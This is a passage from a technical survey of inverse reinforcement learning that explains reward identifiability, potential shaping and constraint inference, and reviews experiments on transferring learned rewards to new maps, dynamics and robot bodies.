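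Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inferring constraints with correcting rewards when the learner is given the reward but not the constraint that the expert obeys. The first method infers a cost for forbidden actions, then maximises the reward while keeping the total cost within a limit. The second adds a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

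Their example is a grid of two columns and five rows, with a forbidden cell on the direct route to the goal. The goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.7. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain the expert's detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves from four of the cells sometimes go astray. The agent compares these values one step before the forbidden cell:

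| Environment | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.40 |
| New | −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5.78 = 4.05 |

The agent now enters the forbidden cell. The larger goal reward would have caused this even without the unreliable moves, since the detour would then be worth 4.80. A correction of −6 would have kept the agent out in both environments and explained the demonstrations equally well. But the expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty exceeds 2.5, not how large it needs to be elsewhere. With an explicit constraint and a budget of zero, any positive cost is enough to keep the agent out.

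Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred hard constraint prevents the forbidden actions in the new environment if the estimation error is small enough. The guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more than the expert's policy in both environments. If the railway line wasn't a short cut in the first town, the expert's behaviour there gives the learner no evidence of a ban on it, even if the line is a short cut in the next town.

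Safety alone is easy to achieve by forbidding everything outside the expert's route. To show that the transferred constraint also allows good performance, Yue and colleagues assume that the true constraints are the same in both environments, the transition probabilities are similar, and every policy visits all the permitted states often enough.

The safety guarantee does not hold for soft constraints, which allow some cost. Suppose the true cost of a cell is 1, the budget is 0.8 and the learner infers a cost of 0.85, ignoring discounting. Both costs exceed the budget and rule out the cell. If the agent reaches the cell only 90% of the time in the new environment, the expected inferred cost falls to 0.765 and the learner allows the route, although the expected true cost is 0.9, which is over budget. Inferred costs are still safer than corrected rewards when the reward changes. When Yue and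 colleagues raised the goal's value from 1 to 2 on one grid with a soft constraint, the corrected reward became unsafe at 1.6, while the inferred cost stayed safe throughout.

They also tested hard constraints on four 7-by-7 grids. Between the original and new environments, random moves rose from 5% to 10% and the goal's reward rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The corrected rewards reached good performance sooner in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. The inferred constraints kept policies safe there, and the agent's reward approached the expert's. A simulated running robot showed the same pattern over three runs. A fixed penalty handles a rise in the goal's reward badly, so the gap between the methods on the grids would have been smaller if only the map had changed.

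The price of an inferred constraint is more data. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9. (Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that the real difference is this large.)

These results also apply to methods that turn a formula into reward weights. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the weight of 8.2 on red cells is a fixed penalty, which a larger reward for reaching the goal could outweigh. If the formula is available and the new map has the right labels, reapplying the formula is safer than relying on the weight.

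Inferred constraints may not transfer fully either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) refers in its title to the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure. For an off-road vehicle, this set could include both a steep slope and the approach to it. How far the set extends depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, so a constraint learned from one vehicle could be too strict or too lenient for another.

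### Measuring how much error is tolerable

Deleting one clause on one grid shows little about how much specification error these methods tolerate. A better experiment would start with a correct formula, correct labels and demonstrations that obey the rules, then introduce one kind of fault at a time. Researchers could delete safety clauses, delete memory clauses, add false clauses that either fit or contradict the demonstrations, change 1%, 5% or 20% of the labels, or replace a similar share of the demonstrations with runs that break the rules.

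Each version of the task would be tested with four learners: one that uses the formula only in the state space, one with a satisfaction term, one with a constraint on the policy, and one that also infers missing constraints. Plain IRL and a planner that uses only the formula would be the baselines. The number of demonstrations and the settings of μ and λ should also vary, because they determine which source of information the learner follows when the sources conflict.

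The researchers would then measure the true reward and the probability of satisfying the correct formula, both near the fault and elsewhere. They should run each learned reward with and without the formula to see whether the weights contain the requirement. The error rate at which a learner starts to do worse than plain IRL would be a practical limit on how wrong its specification can be. They could also record how often the learner could have warned the user, for example because the demonstrations had a low probability of satisfying the formula.

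## When theory says a learned reward carries over to a new environment

The driver who crossed 6 cells of road instead of 4 cells of grass moves to a new town, where she must choose between 9 cells of road and 4 of grass. The road is better if 9r < 4g, which means g > 2.25r, but her old choice showed only that g ≥ 1.5r. Learned rewards with g = 2r and g = 3r both make her old choice the right one, but in the new town the first would send a car across the grass and the second would keep it on the road.

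The learner doesn't need the exact ratio. If she had also crossed 2 cells of grass to avoid 4 cells of road, then g ≤ 2r, so the penalty for 4 cells of grass is at most 8r, which is less than 9r. The grass is therefore the better route under every reward that fits both choices. Identifiability is the extent to which demonstrations determine the reward. Transfer doesn't require full identifiability, because the rewards that remain possible only have to agree on what to do in the new environment.

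### Changes to the reward that change no choice

Watching the same choice for longer doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the driver follows the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1, and the learner has seen so many trips that it knows her choice probabilities exactly. She takes the road 88% of the time, which means that 4g − 6r = 2. Her lapses are useful here, because they turn an inequality into an equation. But many pairs of penalties satisfy it:

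| Road penalty r | Grass penalty g | Takes the road, old map | Takes the road, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 88% | 2% |

Down the table, the grass penalty rises by 3 units for every 2-unit rise in the road penalty. On the old map, each such increase adds 12 units to each route (6 × 2 for the road and 4 × 3 for the grass), so her choice stays the same. On the new map, it adds 18 units to the road route and 12 to the grass route.

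This is a case of potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward

F(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ]

Along a run, the average discounted total of these terms is Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, in which everything cancels except Φ(s₀). Every policy therefore gains the same amount from a given starting state. The value of every action in state s rises by Φ(s), so neither a strict optimiser nor a softmax policy changes its behaviour. (If the task ends, Φ must be zero at the end.)

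On the driver's old map, Φ is −12 at the start and rises by 2 with each road cell or by 3 with each grass cell, so both routes bring it to 0 at the destination. On the new map, Φ would have to rise by 18 along one route and by 12 along the other, which is impossible for a function of the state because both routes connect the same two places.

Shaping can also cause problems when the map stays the same and only the transition probabilities change. Suppose a driver can turn onto a ring road, where she pays a toll of 8 at the junction and receives a benefit of 10 one step later, or go straight on for nothing. With γ = 0.9, turning is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. A learner could instead infer a reward of 1 for turning and 0 on the ring road, which is the same reward shaped by a potential of −10 on the ring road. In winter the junction is icy, and half the attempted turns end with the car going straight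 on after she has paid the toll. Turning is now worth −8 + 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so she should go straight on, but under the learned reward turning is still worth 1.

In general, if the probabilities change from T to T′, the old shaping term equals a harmless shaping term for T′ plus a false reward of

γ ( E_T′[ Φ(s′) ] − E_T[ Φ(s′) ] )

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of the form Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A reward R(s, a) has already averaged over the next state, using the old probabilities. For the icy junction, the resulting difference is 0.9 × (−5 + 10) = 4.5, which equals the difference between 1 and −3.5. A reward that may depend on the next state avoids this problem.

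Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the only thing a maximum-entropy expert leaves open, if the learner knows her exact policy, the environment, the discount factor and her temperature λ = 1/β. For every function v of the state there is exactly one reward that produces her policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ]

On a map with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward. An expert who never makes mistakes reveals much less, because any positive reward for the action she takes, with zero for the others, would explain her behaviour.

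### What linearity adds

A linear reward has only as many unknowns as features. Two sets of weights θ and θ′ give the same maximum causal entropy policy exactly when their difference is a shaping term:

(θ − θ′)·φ(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ] for some Φ

So the demonstrations determine the weights if no nonzero combination of features has this form. One can check this before recording any demonstrations by building a matrix with a row for each state-action pair. The matrix has a column for each feature and a column for each state, which contains the shaping term produced by raising that state's potential alone. With d features and γ below 1, the weights are determined if the matrix has rank |S| + d.

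The driver's old map fails the test because "2 per road cell and 3 per grass cell" has the forbidden form. If the map also had a choice between 4 road cells and 2 grass cells, a combination of a per road cell and b per grass cell would have to satisfy both 6a = 4b and 4a = 2b, which is possible only if a = b = 0. More junctions usually help because each adds conditions without adding weights.

A feature that is always 1 fails the test in any task that never ends. This is harmless because adding a constant to the reward of such a task does not change the agent's choices in any environment. Researchers therefore usually try to identify the reward only "up to a constant".

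Cao and colleagues also study rewards that depend only on the state. When moves are deterministic, they call two states linked if both can be reached in one move from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. One expert then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

A chessboard on which every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this condition, because each move switches between black and white squares. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 0.9 from that of every white one doesn't change which moves are best, since the agent has to alternate between the colours. But on a new board that lets the agent stand still, it could stay on a black square forever and collect an extra 10 in discounted reward.

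### Watching the expert in several environments

If the expert acts on the same reward in two environments, a change to the reward leaves the expert's behavior the same in both only if it is a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an easily checked condition for "enough" in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They place the |S| shaping columns for each environment side by side in one matrix, and the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank can't be 2|S| because a constant reward is a shaping term in every environment.

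The condition is often easy to meet. Randomly generated transitions with 18 states and five actions had the required rank of 35 in all 100 draws. On a grid of 100 cells, observing one expert with 20% random movement and another with 40% was enough. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

It never holds if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the driver gets an unknown bonus on sunny days. She can't affect the weather, so the bonus doesn't affect her choices, and observing any number of experts wouldn't reveal it. For the same reason, an error in estimating the bonus does no harm on a new map as long as she still can't affect the weather.

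Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a third environment. Every change to the reward that is a shaping term in both observed environments must also be one in the third. This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because if it fails, some reward fits both experts but gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment. The driver's old map meets the condition for a new map with routes of 12 road cells or 8 grass cells, because adding 2 units per road cell and 3 per grass cell adds 24 to both routes. Every row of the table above gives a 98% chance that she takes the road there. In a grid with random wind, four experts with different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained undetermined.

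The paper's strongest example for linear rewards is a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Each of its 400 states combines the firm's capital with productivity shocks the firm can't influence. With an unrestricted reward, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, short of the required 799. The true reward is a weighted sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and investment). When these features were supplied, the extended matrix had rank 803 (2 × 400 + 3) and the two experts determined the weights exactly, though this guarantee depends on the three features being the right ones.

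Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from a teacher who never errs can leave the weights undetermined if it all comes from one environment. This happens when runs in a second environment can differ in a combination of features that no two runs in the first can produce. The simplest case is a feature missing from the first environment, such as gravel in a town that has none. In their example, two grids have the same white and grey cells in different layouts. All the weights that fit one grid also fit the other, but some weights that fit the other grid don't fit the first, so it matters which grid the teacher uses.

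They also find that with unlimited data, comparing any two runs narrows down the weights more than demonstrations do. For example, demonstrations on the driver's old map compare routes from the same start, where the potential is the same, so shaping cancels. If she instead said whether she would rather cross all 6 cells of road or just the last 2 cells of grass, she would be comparing runs that start at different potentials, and shaping would not cancel. With only five queries, demonstrations were more informative, because each implies many comparisons.

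### When two environments are almost the same

When the expert's policies are known exactly, a rank condition determines whether the learned reward transfers. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition can hold while the learned reward is as wrong as possible. In its example, a good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives 0. Actions have no effect in one training environment. In the other, one action in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely, and the rank condition holds however small this effect is. The expert acts almost at random in both environments, so a reward of −1 for the good state explains her behaviour almost perfectly.

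In a new environment, the agent can choose to stay in the bad state, and the good state lasts forever. The reversed reward then loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step totals 10. (The paper's formula for this environment appears to name the wrong state. As printed, it would give a loss of only about 1.1.)

The road-and-grass example shows the same weakness with less extreme numbers. If the true penalties are 1 and 2, the driver takes the road 27% of the time on the new map. The learner has the driver's records from the old map and one other town. After 120 trips on the old map, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so suppose the learner records 85% instead of 88%, and the other record is exact.

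| Choice in the other town | Inferred r | Inferred g | Predicted road use, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 road or 8 grass | 0.47 | 1.14 | 58% |
| 4 road or 2 grass | 0.87 | 1.73 | 30% |

Both towns would determine the penalties if the records were perfect. But the ratio 13 to 8 is close to the original 6 to 4, so the two equations are nearly the same, and a small error in one produces a large error in the solution. Cao and colleagues also warn about this sensitivity.

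The rank condition tests only whether the shaping terms of two environments share a direction other than the constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which measure how close the terms come to sharing one. They use these angles to prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any transition probabilities if the training environments differ enough and the reward fits the experts closely enough. A reward learned from one expert can transfer to small changes in the probabilities.

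### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are expensive and environments are cheap to change, the learner can choose where to ask for the next one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for linear rewards. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments. It then picks the one where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. For a new environment, their bound on the loss has the form

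C / N + g B²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of demonstrations, C depends on the training environments, and B limits the length of the weight vector. The number g measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on combinations of weights that none of the training environments can reveal.

More demonstrations shrink only the first term. For the driver, a million more trips on the old map would still not show whether she takes the road on the new one. If g is zero, the second term vanishes and the loss falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

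The algorithm often chose mazes with no route to the goal. An expert who can't reach the goal wanders at random, which shows that the cells she can reach all have the same reward. Observing an expert can therefore be useful even in an environment where the task is impossible. In all of Villin and colleagues' experiments, the features only identified the state and action, so the results don't show how much a short list of meaningful features would help.

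### Fixing the reward of one action

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to specify the reward for one action in every state. If two rewards agree on that action everywhere, the potential Φ by which they differ must satisfy Φ(s) = γ E[ Φ(s′) ] in every state. The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1, Φ must be zero everywhere. One environment is therefore enough to determine the reward, provided the specified rewards are right.

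Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take such a normalisation as given and study how errors from finite data carry over to the new environment. The usual procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and plugs it into the planning problem for the new one, so any misfit from the first step enters the second as a false reward. They instead solve both sets of equations together, which removes the first-order effect of that misfit but leaves errors from the estimated transition probabilities of both environments.

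In a simulator of sepsis treatment with few demonstrations, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error of the state values in the new environment from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting policy barely improved, with its loss falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

Neither procedure can correct a wrong normalisation. If someone sets the reward for driving on to 0 everywhere, the learner will infer a reward of 1 for turning onto the ring road, and it will keep paying the toll when the junction is icy. Hao and colleagues use "no treatment" as the reference action in their simulator. Outside a simulator, a doctor would have to know how bad it is to leave a patient untreated in each state of health, which is close to what IRL is meant to infer.

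### Assumptions that fail in practice

The most demanding assumption is that the learner knows the expert's exact policy. The formula for the reward contains log π(a | s), so the inferred reward is very sensitive to the probabilities of rare actions. Actions with probabilities of 1% and 0.1% differ in inferred reward by 2.3λ if they lead to equally valuable states, and a hundred recordings are too few to distinguish them. If the driver takes the road on all of 50 trips, the true share could easily be anything from 94% upwards. The learner then again has only an inequality, roughly 4g − 6r ≥ 2.75.

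Some researchers characterise the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note of Metelli and colleagues (2021). But *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that if the data miss at least one state at every stage of the task, the rewards certain to belong to this set are almost constant, and therefore useless for planning.

The theory for softmax experts also assumes that the learner knows how reliable the expert is. If she is equally careless in every environment, a wrong guess only rescales the weights and leaves the preferred route unchanged. If her carelessness varies, a wrong guess can distort the weights in ways that matter more. Suppose the driver is twice as distracted on the old map as the learner believes, so that she takes the road 73% of the time, but behaves as assumed in the town with 13 cells of road or 8 of grass. The learner would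 infer r = −1 and g = −1.25, as if she enjoyed both surfaces, and predict that she takes the road on the new map 98% of the time. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the learner misjudges the expert, with an added error proportional to her suboptimality.

Discount factors raise a similar problem. Two experts with different discount factors can help identify the reward, but only if the learner knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that if the learner assumes the wrong ones, the rewards that fit all the experts may not include the true one.

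The transition probabilities are usually estimated from data too, and Rolland and colleagues show how much error the rank condition can tolerate. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the condition holds for the true environments when the second-smallest singular value of the condition's matrix, computed from the estimates, is above ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025. Meeting it guarantees only that the reward is unique given perfect policies, and the example with the good and bad states shows that this is not enough.

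### What a task specification can settle

The learner can't infer from a formula how much worse grass is than road. Both routes satisfy "Reach the destination and never touch the railway line", so adding this formula leaves every row of the first table as plausible as before. But if the formula forbids grass, the learner no longer needs the ratio between the two. A specification helps with transfer mainly by settling some decisions that would otherwise depend on the reward. It may also let the designer drop features from the reward, and a reward with fewer features is easier to identify.

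A task automaton can make the reward harder to identify if the reward has a separate weight on mud for each stage of the courier's task. If all the mud in town lies on the way to the depot, the recordings can't determine the weight for the second leg. Similarly, the reward machines that Shehab and colleagues recover match the true machine's behaviour only in the environment where the expert acted.

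Rewards for progress through the automaton add another ambiguity. Suppose the courier collects and delivers the parcel in every recorded run and has no way to stop halfway. Ignoring discounting, a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel then explains the runs as well as a reward of 9 for collecting it and 1 for delivering it. In a new town, the leg to the customer costs 5 and the agent is free to stop before it. With the first reward, the agent delivers the parcel for a net gain of 5 on that leg, but with the second it would lose 4, so it keeps the parcel. If the planner also uses the formula as a constraint, so that every run must end with a delivery, both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

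When the demonstrations are consistent with many sets of weights, a satisfaction term in the training objective can also select one of them, as it did for the weight on red cells in Wen, Papusha and Topcu's experiment. Theorems about what can be inferred from an expert's behaviour cannot guarantee that such a weight carries over to a new map, because the demonstrations did not determine it.

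## How learned rewards have performed in new environments

The assumptions behind the theory rarely hold exactly, so only experiments can show how well learned rewards transfer in practice. But papers use the word "generalisation" for at least five different tests, and success in one says little about the others. For the driver, they would be:

- new starting points on the same map, such as a street that no recording covers;
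- a new map with the same features, such as another town with road and grass in different places;
- new dynamics, such as the same streets in winter, when the car skids;
- new object types, such as vans and bicycles where the recordings contained only cars, described by the same measurements of size and speed;
- features never seen in training, such as gravel in a town where all the recordings come from road and grass.

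Her preferences stay the same in all five. Some experiments also change the goal, which changes the true reward, so the learner needs information about the new goal.

It also matters what help the learner gets in the new environment. In the strictest test, the learner keeps the learned reward fixed, gets no new demonstrations, and computes a new policy.

### Starting somewhere else on the same map

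The easiest test is to change the starting point. On Wen, Papusha and Topcu's 10-by-10 grid, the policy trained with the satisfaction term was likely to succeed even from cells that no demonstration had visited. Djeumou and colleagues also changed their simulated robot's starting points. Both methods used a formula and a linear reward, and both gave the learner a model of the whole map.

Without such a model, a learned reward can fail even this test. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained rewards on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane from different sides. The maximum entropy methods produced a reward shaped like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. An agent that starts between the arms gets almost no indication of which way to go.

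Their own method learns the reward by checking what a policy does after training on it:

1. The agent practises in the environment and improves its policy a little under the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the improved policy's actions with the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
3. It changes the reward so that the same improvement step would have brought the policy closer to the expert.

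In symbols, let ψ be the parameters of the reward and θ those of the policy. The learner minimises the average of

( π_θ′(s) − a )², where θ′ = θ + α ∇J(θ, ψ)

over the demonstrated states s and actions a. Here ∇J is the direction in which reinforcement learning would change the policy under the current reward. Since θ′ depends on ψ, the algorithm can calculate how a change in the reward would affect the mismatch. The agent practises in states outside the demonstrations, so the reward has to be useful there too.

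Szot and colleagues tested the rewards by training new policies from scratch, first with the old starting points and then with new ones. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, over three repetitions. AIRL, f-IRL and guided cost learning are maximum entropy methods that use approximations, while the fourth method in the table computes the maximum entropy objective exactly.

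| Method | New policy, old starting points | New policy, new starting points |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

The paper concludes that maximum entropy rewards overfit the demonstrations, but the evidence is mixed. AIRL and f-IRL did worse from new starting points than from old ones, although AIRL's standard error of 0.78 is larger than its average. Exact maximum entropy did almost as badly from the old starting points as from the new ones, and guided cost learning did worse from the old ones, so the change of starting point can't explain those two methods' poor results.

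The AIRL reward also worked when the new policy was trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, and the policy ended close to the goal. The reward was therefore highest in roughly the right place, and its main flaw was that it guided the search poorly. This is a smaller problem for methods that solve a known MDP by value iteration, because they don't have to find the goal by exploring.

All the rewards in this comparison were neural networks, including the one trained by exact maximum entropy, so it did not test linear rewards. A linear reward whose only feature is distance to the goal could not form an X, but one that used Wen and colleagues' feature for repeating a demonstrated move could, because that feature is zero everywhere off the recorded paths.

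A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. The first two columns of results show how a new policy performed after being trained in the larger cube with the learned reward, and the other columns show how the old policy performed there without further training.

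| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 0.4 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original. BC-IRL's reward was clearly more useful there than AIRL's, and the results were similar when the tests excluded goals from the original cube. Comparing rewards with policies is less fair, because only the agents trained with the learned rewards got new practice. Even with that practice, AIRL's reward did no better in the largest cube than AIRL's old policy. Learning a reward therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer than copying the expert.

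### The US Army's simulated terrain

Some nonlinear rewards have worked on new maps, which is a harder test. Levine and colleagues transferred learned rewards to new random highways, and Wang's planner with a weighted automaton worked on new room layouts. In these simulations, the learner received exact features or labels, whereas a robot has to produce its own labels from sensor data.

The US Army Research Laboratory tried Wen and colleagues' method under these more realistic conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes the project's first year. Lennon wanted the specification to mark dangerous terrain, which demonstrations can't distinguish from terrain that is merely unpleasant.

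The team used the laboratory's own robot software in a simulated environment called Camp Lejeune. Representing this environment as a grid could take about 250 by 250 cells. With a task automaton of six states, the product MDP would have 375,000 states, compared with 600 for Wen and colleagues' grid. The robot builds its map as it drives, labeling each patch of ground by terrain type, so the team first drove it around a region and then extracted a grid from the map.

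The robot learned from demonstrations to prefer road to grass, and it avoided the no-go areas in the specification. But Lennon reports that the behaviour learned from demonstrations was unreliable, without giving success rates, and could not tell why. The robot sometimes changed how it classified the terrain as it moved, so the policy may have been acting on wrong labels. What the robot had learned in one region may also not have applied in another. Running the same policy with the simulator's true terrain labels could have helped to separate these explanations.

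The report also stresses that a policy learned on one grid applies only to that grid. The learned reward may be more portable. A planner could label a new map, rebuild the product MDP from the same formula and solve the forward problem with the learned weights. A weight on grass would still apply on the new map, but Wen and colleagues' bonus for demonstrated moves would not.

The team also considered neural rewards. Memarian and colleagues' method, which learns a neural reward and a task automaton together, needed 2,000 to 10,000 iterations on a 14-by-14 grid. Lennon judged this impractical for the much larger simulation. That much training might have been acceptable if the learned reward could be reused in many environments, but Lennon was unsure it could, even though Memarian and colleagues' rewards had carried over to ten new random maps of the same kind. The team stopped this line of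 work and planned to spend the second year on transfer, first between small grids, then between regions of Camp Lejeune and finally between different simulated environments.

### Linear weights on a physical robot

The same laboratory had already used a simpler method on real terrain. In *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2018), Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment learned a linear reward without a task specification. A person drove the robot along a route that showed the desired behaviour, and maximum entropy IRL then set the weights on hand-picked terrain features. The robot's path planner used these weights to calculate a cost for each patch of ground.

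Brady (2018), in the press release *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for soldiers*, describes how a small four-wheeled Clearpath Husky robot learned from a few demonstrations to stay near the edge of a road or to move covertly, using buildings as cover. It did so from various points in the environment, so the method was tested on new starting points at least. The press release gives no success rates, so it shows that the method can run on a real robot but not how reliable it is. Wigness and her colleagues were still studying whether the behaviour would transfer to larger vehicles, which see the ground from a different height and manoeuvre differently.

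The Husky's success and the later difficulties in Camp Lejeune are not directly comparable, but the Husky's method was less vulnerable to labelling errors. Mislabelling a patch of grass as road only gives that patch the wrong cost, whereas a false no-go label can leave a task automaton in its failure state.

### Rewards for a different body

Two recent sets of experiments change the dynamics by disabling some of a simulated robot's legs, so that the same commands produce different movements. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, first showed that a reward learned on one body can work very poorly on another. They used Half Cheetah, a running robot with a front and a rear leg. A reward learned with the rear leg disabled led to a score of 4,867 on the same body, but only 533 when the front leg was disabled instead. A reward learned with the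 front leg disabled led to a score of 5,319 on that body.

TraIRL learns from demonstrations on two bodies at once. An encoder network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each body is trained to reconstruct the state from that list. The reward depends only on the list. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's lists from the learner's, and the algorithm uses the discriminator's output to fit the reward. The encoder and the reward then stay fixed while a new policy learns to control a third body, without any demonstrations on it. The scores below use the true reward.

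| New body | TraIRL | Best rival | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, both legs working | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant (four legs), legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Ant, only leg 0 working | 152 | 169 | 1,655 |

In the first three rows, TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's score. The test in the last row was designed to make the method fail. Leg 0 was disabled in both training tasks and was the only working leg in the test, so the learner had never seen an expert use it. Every method failed on this combination of new dynamics and a feature never seen in training. One demonstration on the new body raised TraIRL's score to 1,397.

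The Half Cheetah result also depends heavily on a setting that controls how smooth the discriminator must be. With this setting at 10, the score on the new body was 5,835. At 5 it was 3,989, and at 1 it was 3,228, well below the best rival. The training tasks gave no warning of this, because they had their highest scores at 1. A user who didn't know the true reward on the new body could easily have chosen the wrong value. (The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about the main result. Its table gives 5,835, but the accompanying text gives 4,746 for the same setting, which would leave only a small lead.)

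Gui and Doshi found that forward speed influenced the compressed states more than any other measurement for both robots, which makes sense for a running task. A simpler linear reward with forward speed as one of its features might therefore have carried over just as well, but the experiments don't include one.

In another test, the learner had to scratch a person's itch with a robot arm, using a reward learned from two feeding tasks. The goal was different in this task, and the learned reward alone led to a score of only −20.1, compared with −1.2 for the expert. The researchers then added a fixed bonus for reaching the goal, which raised the score to −3.8. The best rival method scored −10.1 with the same bonus. The bonus required someone to identify the goal states, a small piece of task information that the demonstrations did not contain.

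### New pairings of body and goal

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, change both the dynamics and the goal. For example, the learner might see one robot run forwards with an injured leg and walk with all its legs working. It would then have to run forwards with all its legs working, having seen that goal and those dynamics only separately.

The method trains two encoders. One describes what a state reveals about the body, z_b(s), and the other what it reveals about the goal, z_g(s). The reward is

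R(s) = z_b(s)·m_b + z_g(s)·m_g

where m_b is the average description of the expert's states on the same body, and m_g is the average for the same goal. The agent therefore earns more for states that resemble the expert's in both respects. Given the encoders, this is a weighted sum, but the features come from neural networks instead of a known list.

On four simulated robots, the new method's policies for new pairings reached 93–97% of the expert's score. The two best competing methods reached 88–92%, and TraIRL reached 50–57%. TraIRL did as well as the new method when only the body changed, so its weakness was handling new goals.

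However, the reward does not transfer without help from the expert. For each new pairing, the learner received 20% of the states from one expert run and also practised in the new setting while still learning the reward. The table shows the results on Half Cheetah when the learner received fewer of these states.

| Share of an expert run from the new setting | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
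| Share of the expert's score | 95% | 53% | 27% | 4% |

The learner also receives a label for the current stage of the task, such as standing, walking or running. Each stage has its own averages m_b and m_g, so the reward depends on progress, much as it can in a product MDP. The labels are the closest these neural methods come to a task specification, but they don't prohibit anything, and the learner has no formula to check. Ignoring the stages when training the encoders lowered the score from 93% to 82% of the expert's on Ant, and from 95% to 88% on Half Cheetah.

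In a harder test, a robot arm had to feed, give a drink to or scratch a simulated person without hitting a pillar, which could be in any of ten positions. In new combinations of task and pillar position, the method succeeded 62% of the time and the best rival 31%. The robot was the same throughout, so this is closer to a test of new maps than of new dynamics in the usual sense.

### When the reward can't leave home

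Some methods generalise well but don't produce a reusable reward. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a learner with only 2 to 25 demonstrations of its target task, but 200 of each of several related tasks. The objects, table and robot arm start in different positions each time, so the experiments test the learner on new starting points and layouts.

Their reward has two parts:

R = d(s, a) + λ ( p(s) − p(s′) )

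The first part, d, estimates how likely an expert at this task would be to take action a in state s, and is trained partly on demonstrations of related tasks. The second part uses an estimate, p, of how many steps away the nearest expert state is, and rewards the agent for getting closer. Without discounting, this is potential shaping, so it guides the search without changing which policy is optimal. The second part addresses the weakness that Szot and colleagues found in rewards that are low everywhere outside the demonstrations.

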